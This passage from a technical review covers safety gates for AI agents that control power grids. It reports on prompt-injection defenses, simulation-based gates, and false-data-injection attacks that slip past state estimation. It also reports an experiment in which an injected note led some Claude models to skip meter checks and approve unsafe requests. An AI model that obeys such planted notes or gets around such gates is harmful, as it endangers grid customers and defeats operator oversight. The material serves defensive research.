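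Token use varies widely between designs. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step. With five attempts at each task, CaMeL kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%, and an agent that operates equipment may not get five attempts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the overhead limits the use of label tracking where an agent has to respond quickly. For example, switching during a storm can't wait a few minutes, as a morning review of caps can.

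### No results yet from control systems

None of these evaluations connected an agent to a SCADA server or a PLC, even a simulated one. They tested agents on office work, banking, travel, shopping, software and web browsing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* comes closest to an OT test. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran their version of CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They measured how much useful work the agents could still do on it, but attacked the agents only on a different benchmark. Across their tests, the strongest models lost a modest amount of useful work.

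Results from office software may not carry over to infrastructure. An email system can record who sent a message, but a plain Modbus reading is just a register value with no proof of its origin. The program around the agent could label the reading with the connection it arrived on, but not with who last altered it. The benchmarks also count an attack as successful when the agent makes the attacker's tool call, but on a distribution network, the same call to raise nine caps may be harmless in the evening and damaging at noon.

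A more informative test would run a plain agent and a reader-actor pair on a simulated power line and send both the same mix of genuine and forged notices. It would count how often each design pushed the voltage out of range and how often each left customers' solar units capped for no reason.

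## Checking actions against the physical process when measurements may be false

Permissions and trust labels don't change with the load on a line, so they can allow the same call whether or not it is safe. Suppose the vendor's notice is genuine, the dispatcher has asked for the change, and the agent's call to raise the nine caps on line 12 passes every access rule. The highest voltage on the line is 1.043, on a scale where 1 is the nominal voltage and 1.05 is the limit. On a cloudy morning the extra exports might add 0.002 and do no harm. At noon they add 0.012, which takes the voltage to 1.055, above the limit.

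Agents can also produce such commands without an attacker. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural network run by three agents: one forecast supply and demand, one estimated the voltages, and one controlled batteries and solar units. In the worst case, a unit or scale error in the control agent's message raised the highest voltage to 1.067, although every measurement was correct and no agent reported an error. Errors planted in the other two agents led to an unsafe action in only 3 of 257 episodes, which suggests that a check is most useful just before the command reaches the equipment.

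A gate is a program outside the agent that approves or blocks each proposed action. It can stop commands like these if it first simulates their effects.

### Simulating a command before releasing it

TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy published in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes one command from a short list: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load, or do nothing.
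2. The gate checks that the command names real equipment and that its numbers are in range.
3. It applies the command to a network twin, which is a mathematical model of the grid loaded with the current measurements, and calculates the resulting power flows.
4. It releases the command only if the modeled grid stays connected, no line exceeds its rating, every generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected load stays within a fixed budget.

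In short:

release = command is well formed AND predicted state is within all limits

If either condition fails, the command is not carried out, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits it would have broken. The rule does not depend on the text that led to the command, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising a hidden instruction.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard model of a small transmission grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. In 500 simulated attacks, the source of the proposals produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. TwinGridShield also refused no safe commands, and a typical check took 0.18 milliseconds.

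These trials didn't use a language model. The commands came from a random source that Rafy had set to pick an unsafe one 84% of the time, so the results don't show how often a real agent would fall for an attack. The score was perfect because Rafy used the same model, measurements and limits to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate. As the paper acknowledges, this confirms that the program follows its own rule, which is worth knowing but doesn't show that the rule keeps a real grid safe.

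In a second experiment, the simulated grid differed from the gate's model of it. When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the gate accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. Suppose the model rates a line at 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80. The gate approves a command that puts 95 megawatts on it, and the line is overloaded by 19%. When the ratings were only 5% too high, the gate still accepted 10% of the unsafe commands. When the measured load at each point was wrong by up to 20%, it accepted 5.6%, fewer than in either case above, because some of the errors canceled out.

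The distributor couldn't use TwinGridShield as it stands, because the export caps exist to control voltage. TwinGridShield uses a simplified calculation, called DC power flow, that covers the flow of power but not voltage. A gate for the caps needs the fuller AC calculation.

Many power-grid agents already call programs that do such calculations, but that doesn't mean they have a separate check that can stop an action. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) distinguishes systems with such a check from those that merely pass on a solver's output. It counts Grid-Agent's sandbox as only a partial check because the design does not guarantee a safe result when validation fails.

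Even with an accurate model, a check can miss a problem that appears later. TwinGridShield checks each command against conditions at one moment, but an export cap stays in force until somebody changes it. If the agent raises the nine caps to 100% at nine in the evening, the simulation shows no change in voltage because the solar units are producing nothing. The caps are still at 100% at noon the next day, when the units can export again. The distributor's gate would therefore have to simulate the brightest hour the caps might cover, or make them expire at sunrise.

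Two requests can also each pass the check even though their combined effect would fail it. If a line's voltage is 1.040 and each request would add 0.006, the gate predicts 1.046 for each, but carrying out both raises the voltage to 1.052. The gate should handle requests for the same line one at a time and wait for fresh readings in between.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

Wrong line ratings are usually an accident. An attacker can corrupt the gate's information on purpose. Suppose someone has broken into the cloud service that relays readings from the solar units on line 12, and it now reports a highest voltage of 1.034 instead of 1.043. The limit is still 1.05:

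| Source of the reading | Voltage now | Predicted rise | Predicted result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar units' telemetry (falsified) | 1.034 | 0.012 | 1.046 | approve |
| A customer's electricity meter | 1.043 | 0.012 | 1.055 | refuse |

The agent reads the first row and proposes to raise the caps. An ordinary gate repeats the sum using the same row and approves. The approval adds no assurance because the proposal and the check rely on the same source. Xia calls this shared-evidence failure.

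The break-in is plausible. Xia cites the security company Forescout, which in 2025 disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. (An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the alternating current that the grid uses.) A prompt-injection filter would not catch a false voltage, because the reading contains no text. Trust labels would help only if they marked the solar units' readings as untrusted and the gate had more reliable data to use instead.

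### Why software for spotting bad readings can miss the attack

Meters fail often enough that control centers already look for bad readings. They use state estimation, which uses a model of the grid to find the voltages that best fit the available measurements. A reading that disagrees strongly with the rest produces a large residual, which is the difference between the measured value and the value the estimate implies.

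Take three equally accurate meters at one point on the line, for which the best estimate is the average:

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.042, 1.043, 1.044 (true) | 1.043 | −0.001, 0, +0.001 |
| 1.042, 1.043, 1.017 (one falsified) | 1.034 | +0.008, +0.009, −0.017 |
| 1.033, 1.034, 1.035 (all falsified) | 1.034 | −0.001, 0, +0.001 |

The crude attack in the second row sets off an alarm. The attack in the third row produces the same false estimate, but its residuals are identical to those of the true readings.

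Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked this out for whole grids. In the linear model they used, the readings z depend on the state x of the grid through a matrix H, plus measurement errors e:

z = Hx + e

The software calculates an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds Hc to the readings. The new residual is

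(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

so it hasn't changed at all. The attacker doesn't need to control every meter, only those whose readings have to change. On a test grid with 1,122 meters, ten were usually enough to plant a chosen error in one variable.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged practical limits to this attack. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and faults, and has to tamper with meters that are often inside protected substations. The researchers also expected that experienced operators might notice something odd. Solar units make the tampering easier because their readings can pass through a vendor's cloud service. If an agent acts on the estimate without a dispatcher, there is also no experienced operator to notice a problem.

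Local distribution lines are also easier targets because they have few meters. Xia's estimator fills the gaps with forecasts of customers' demand that are typically off by 30%. Near a solar unit, the estimate depends almost entirely on the unit's own readings, so there is little other data that could reveal a false one.

### A check that uses separate meters

Xia's experiment closely resembles the distributor's situation. It uses a standard model of a distribution line, the IEEE 123-bus feeder, with 26 solar installations that can produce 8.13 megawatts in total. Each request is to let a group of two to five installations, held to at most 20% of their available power, export more. One simulation represents the real grid, and the gate works from a second simulation built from the operator's records and measurements. All 1,654 requests in the full set would end close to the limit of 1.05, either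 above or below it.

The attacker controls all telemetry from the solar units and knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't alter SCADA readings or customers' meters. Xia's proposed gate relies on those meters. It first runs the ordinary check, including the test for bad readings, and then does the following:

1. It picks the four metered points where the request should raise the voltage most.
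2. It reads those meters, adds the predicted rise to each reading, and refuses the request if any result exceeds 1.05.
3. It carries out a quarter or half of the change and compares the actual rise with the predicted one.
4. If everything agrees, it releases the rest. Otherwise it sends the request to an operator, along with the check that failed.

If the gate picked the points with the highest estimated voltage in the first step, an attacker could falsify the estimate so that the gate checked other points. In Xia's tests, choosing points that way raised the share of unsafe requests that passed the meter check from about 3% to 15%.

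These were the main results, with the attacker choosing whichever of three versions of the attack worked best against each gate:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests refused, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
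| Ordinary check that asks the solar units again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Separate meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

Adding a safety margin performed badly because an attacker who knows that the gate now stops at 1.045 can falsify the readings a little further. Querying the solar units again was nearly useless because the attacker returns the same false values the second time.

The way the gate used the meters also mattered. Xia tried feeding the same four readings into the state estimator along with the falsified ones. The four readings typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the truth. In the distributor's case, that would raise the estimate from 1.034 to about 1.035, and the request would still pass. When both methods were adjusted to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct comparison approved 8%.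 An estimator that gave very little weight to all solar telemetry did almost as well as the direct comparison, but the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust.

Every safe request in the test ended within 1% of the limit, so the 22% refusal rate is less alarming than it would be for ordinary requests. The meter check's refusals were concentrated among requests within 0.25% of the limit, and it almost never refused those more than 0.75% below it. Still, CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. If 10 of 1,000 near-limit requests were unsafe, the gate would stop nearly all 10 but also refuse about 218 safe ones. A dispatcher who finds that about 95% of refusals are mistaken may start to override them.

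Xia suggests running the extra check only on requests with a small predicted margin. That would save work, but the predicted margin depends on readings that may be false. An attacker might falsify them further so that a dangerous request appears to have a large margin and skips the check, though this would be more likely to set off the alarm for bad readings.

With more meters, the gate catches more attacks but also refuses more safe requests. Going from one meter to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests it approved under attack from 19% to 0.2% and raised the share of safe requests it refused from 11% to 37%. The meters in the study had fixed errors of about 0.3%, and each added meter is another chance for an error to push a safe request over the limit. Requesting a reading can also take minutes, which is acceptable for the distributor's morning review but much too slow for responding to a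 fault.

### Attacks designed for the new gate

The 3.1% comes from attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker design attacks against the new gate, and those attacks exposed a serious flaw in its first version. That version took its voltage readings from separate meters, but it still predicted the voltage rise from the solar units' own reports of their output.

For example, lifting the cap on a 5-kilowatt unit limited to 1 kilowatt adds 4 kilowatts. If the attacker makes the unit report that it is already producing 4.8 kilowatts, the gate calculates that lifting the cap will add only 0.2 kilowatts and predicts a twentieth of the true rise. The separate meter correctly reads 1.043, but the gate adds 0.0006 to that reading instead of 0.012, and the request passes. Attacks like this got 87% of unsafe requests through, even with the trial step.

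The repair was to have the gate calculate the rise from the caps the operator set, which the attacker can't falsify. After that change, the adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through on a fresh set of cases, compared with 78% against the estimator with the four added readings. On those same cases, even an attack aimed at the ordinary gate got 11% past the new one, so the 3.1% figure was probably somewhat lucky. Most of what got through was minor, and the adapted attacks succeeded with 1.7% of the requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%.

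Twenty percent is a large improvement on 95%, but a real attacker could exceed it. Xia's attacker chose from 18 candidate attacks in each case, and a real one could look for others. The designer of the flawed gate had set out to remove every shared source and overlooked one, so others who build such a gate could make the same mistake.

### Wrong records without an attacker

Distribution lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar unit connects to one of them. Utilities often have the wrong phase on record. If the distributor's records put a unit on phase A when it is on phase B, the gate predicts a voltage rise on A, but the voltage rises on B.

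The separate meters help less here because the gate uses the same records to identify each meter's phase. The trial step was meant to catch such errors by comparing a real change with the prediction. Together, the two checks cut unsafe approvals from 42% to 12%. In most of the remaining failures, the smaller trial step changed the voltage so little that measurement noise hid the discrepancy. A larger step would reveal more but could itself push the line over the limit.

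Customers' meters therefore depend on the company's own records, though not on the solar vendor's cloud. Before the distributor buys a second source of data, it should list everything that both sources depend on.

### Claude models in the agent's place

Xia also tested whether agents would notice the false data themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 received tools for running the state estimator, predicting an action's effect, reading customers' meters and trying part of a change. Each tool result included the source of its data. For comparison, a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request when the telemetry was false.

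The models did not fail in the same way, although Xia expected them to. Without being told to, they read customers' meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, detected that the voltages were higher than the estimate, and reduced, refused or escalated the requests. None of the 174 decisions on unsafe requests with falsified telemetry led to a voltage above the limit.

Ordinary indirect prompt injection could undo this. Xia repeated the test with a one-sentence note in the request data, supposedly from the company that manages the solar units, saying that verification was not required. With the note, Haiku skipped the meters and fully approved two of the 29 unsafe requests. Sonnet approved one after checking twelve meters, all at the solar units and none where the voltage would rise most. Opus was not affected. These numbers are small, and the attacker did not try to adapt the note to the models.

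Wrong phase labels caused more trouble. Haiku's decisions led to violations in 4 of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet's in 1 and Opus's in none. When Xia wrote the checking procedure into the models' instructions, the counts became 1 for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus. These differences are too small to show that the instructions helped or hurt any model, but the instructions didn't prevent violations. A script that followed the written procedure exactly failed in 6 of the 23 cases, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

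Putting the gate outside the models removed seven of their violations and added none. It had little downside, because the models already held back more power than necessary. On safe requests with no attack, they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested, while the trusting script with the gate behind it released 96%. A distributor that relied on a careful model alone would give up more solar power than one that used a simple script and a good gate, although the script let slightly more violations through.

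A further experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate itself as a tool. In one version they could choose whether to call it. In the other, the grid accepted only changes that the gate had approved. With the choice left to them, Haiku called the gate in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations:

| Agent | Violations with voluntary checks | Violations with mandatory checks |
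|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never calls the gate | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

The small increases are within the range of chance. The gate had checked and missed nearly all the models' violations, mostly because of wrong phase labels, so calling it more often couldn't help. The requirement is meant for cases like the last row, where it completely stopped a careless program, though that program then got no requests approved.

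The distributor should still make the check mandatory. The experiment tested only one mild note and two models from one developer, and a better-written note might persuade a model to skip the check much more often. The requirement reduced safe exports by 2 to 5 percentage points, a small loss compared with that risk. The encouraging results also come from agents that had a second source of data and were told where each reading came from. An agent with access only to the solar units' telemetry could not have made the comparison, however careful it was.

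### Safety systems that act whatever the agent commands

Industrial plants have a last line of protection, the safety instrumented system, that takes no commands from the operator's screen. It has its own sensors, a controller that applies fixed rules, and its own valves or switches. According to a definition quoted on the US Department of Energy's site, its purpose is to take a process to a safe state "when predetermined conditions are violated". For example, a float switch at the top of a chemical tank might cut power to the pump, even if SCADA reports that the tank is half empty and an agent has ordered the pump to add more.

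Engineers rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest safety integrity level, a system may fail once in every 10 to 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times more reliable. Suppose a gate misses 3.1% of dangerous commands and the safety system fails once in 100 demands. If the two fail independently, about 3 dangerous commands in 10,000 cause harm. If they read the same sensor, a false reading can defeat both, and the figure could be as high as 3 in 100.

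Safety engineers have long recognized this danger. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, cites reducing common-cause failures as a reason to separate safety systems from ordinary process control. The consultancy E2G's *Engineering 101* warns that a failure in a shared sensor, controller or valve can disable both at once. Xia's rule about separate evidence applies the same idea to agents.

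Separation on paper is not enough to protect safety controllers. In 2017 attackers used malware called TRITON against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security company FireEye's account of such an attack, in which the intruder gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, then tried to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate.

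The controllers had a physical key switch with a position that allowed programming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in that position, and to keep laptops from other networks off the safety network. An operations agent should have no tool that can write to a safety system, and no login on a computer that can.

On an electricity network, relays and inverters provide much of this protection. Under the default settings of IEEE 1547-2018, a US standard for connecting solar units and similar equipment, an inverter disconnects within 2 seconds if the voltage exceeds 1.10 per unit, and within 0.16 seconds at 1.20. Neither rule would help on line 12, where the bad command takes the voltage to 1.055. The inverters would keep exporting power while customers' appliances ran above the distributor's voltage limit. Safety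 systems protect against the hazards their designers specified, which may not include poor service or slow wear.

The voltage at which an inverter trips can also be changed through its communications interface, according to a summary of the standard by NREL, a US government energy laboratory. The standard contains no specific cybersecurity requirements. If the distributor's agent had broad permission to write to that interface, it might be misled into raising the caps and disabling the protection in the same session.

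In Poland, attackers destroyed some of this equipment. On December 29, 2025, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Many devices still had their default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that connected the farms to the grid operators, so the operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. In two cases, the attackers also deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska found that losing all of them would not have destabilized the national grid.

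The incident didn't involve an agent, but it affects how far a distributor can rely on its protection, because a relay that accepts a default password over the network isn't independent of whoever controls that network.

Protective trips can also make a wider problem worse. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, voltage rose rapidly and generators disconnected one after another. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, inverter protection also disconnected rooftop solar units. Enlit World, covering the same report by Europe's association of transmission operators, adds that small solar units were sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid was within its limits.

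Each trip may have protected the equipment behind it, but together the trips removed supply that the grid needed. Automatic systems then disconnected customers to restore the balance, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that this couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Nine small solar units could not start such a collapse. An attacker who could change settings across a manufacturer's whole fleet might do far more damage, and local protection would add to it by disconnecting equipment.

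### From simulated grids to other sectors

None of these gates has controlled real equipment in a published test. Rafy tested on one small grid and Xia on one distribution line, both at single moments in time. This research is still at the first of three stages that CISA recommends, which are testing on simple systems, then on realistic ones that include actual hardware, and only then in production.

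The percentages may not even carry over from one power line to another. Bahi and Masrur trained a verifier to find agents' messages that contradict the physics of the grid. It kept every voltage within limits during the test days on its original network, but on a different network, simpler methods readjusted for that network did better. The verifier also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another, which the distributor's agent might send if its data feed froze for an hour.

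The method is easier to transfer where engineers can predict what a command will do, and process plants often have models that make this possible. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents that propose corrections after a fault in such a plant. A simulation tests each correction, and fixed rules check the result before any command reaches the equipment. If the agents don't find a safe correction in time, the safety system takes over.

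In that design, a refused plan goes back to the agents with the reasons, so they can improve it. This helps in a real emergency, but it also gives a misled agent more attempts. If a gate missed 3.1% of unsafe plans and each attempt were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of 20 unsafe plans got through. Limiting retries would reduce that risk.

Water companies could simulate pressure in much the same way, and a pressure gauge with its own connection could serve the same purpose as the customer's meter. Chemical dosing is harder to check because its effects take longer to appear. Water moving at half a meter per second takes more than five hours to travel ten kilometers, so a trial step that takes minutes on a power line could take most of a day. A laboratory sample would be good independent evidence, but it would arrive long after the agent needed the result.

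Telecom operators have no physical equation, like those for voltage in a power grid, to check measurements against. They can calculate which routes a new configuration would create, but the outcome also depends on traffic and on software faults that the model may not include. Test calls from equipment outside the operator's management system could provide independent evidence, and changing one small area first would serve as a trial.

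The last line of protection differs even more between sectors because, as CISA points out, each has its own safety states and procedures. A chemical plant can usually shut down to protect people, at a cost. But if a telecom operator's safety system switched off the network, emergency calls would fail, so a gate that can't reach a decision there should leave the existing configuration running.
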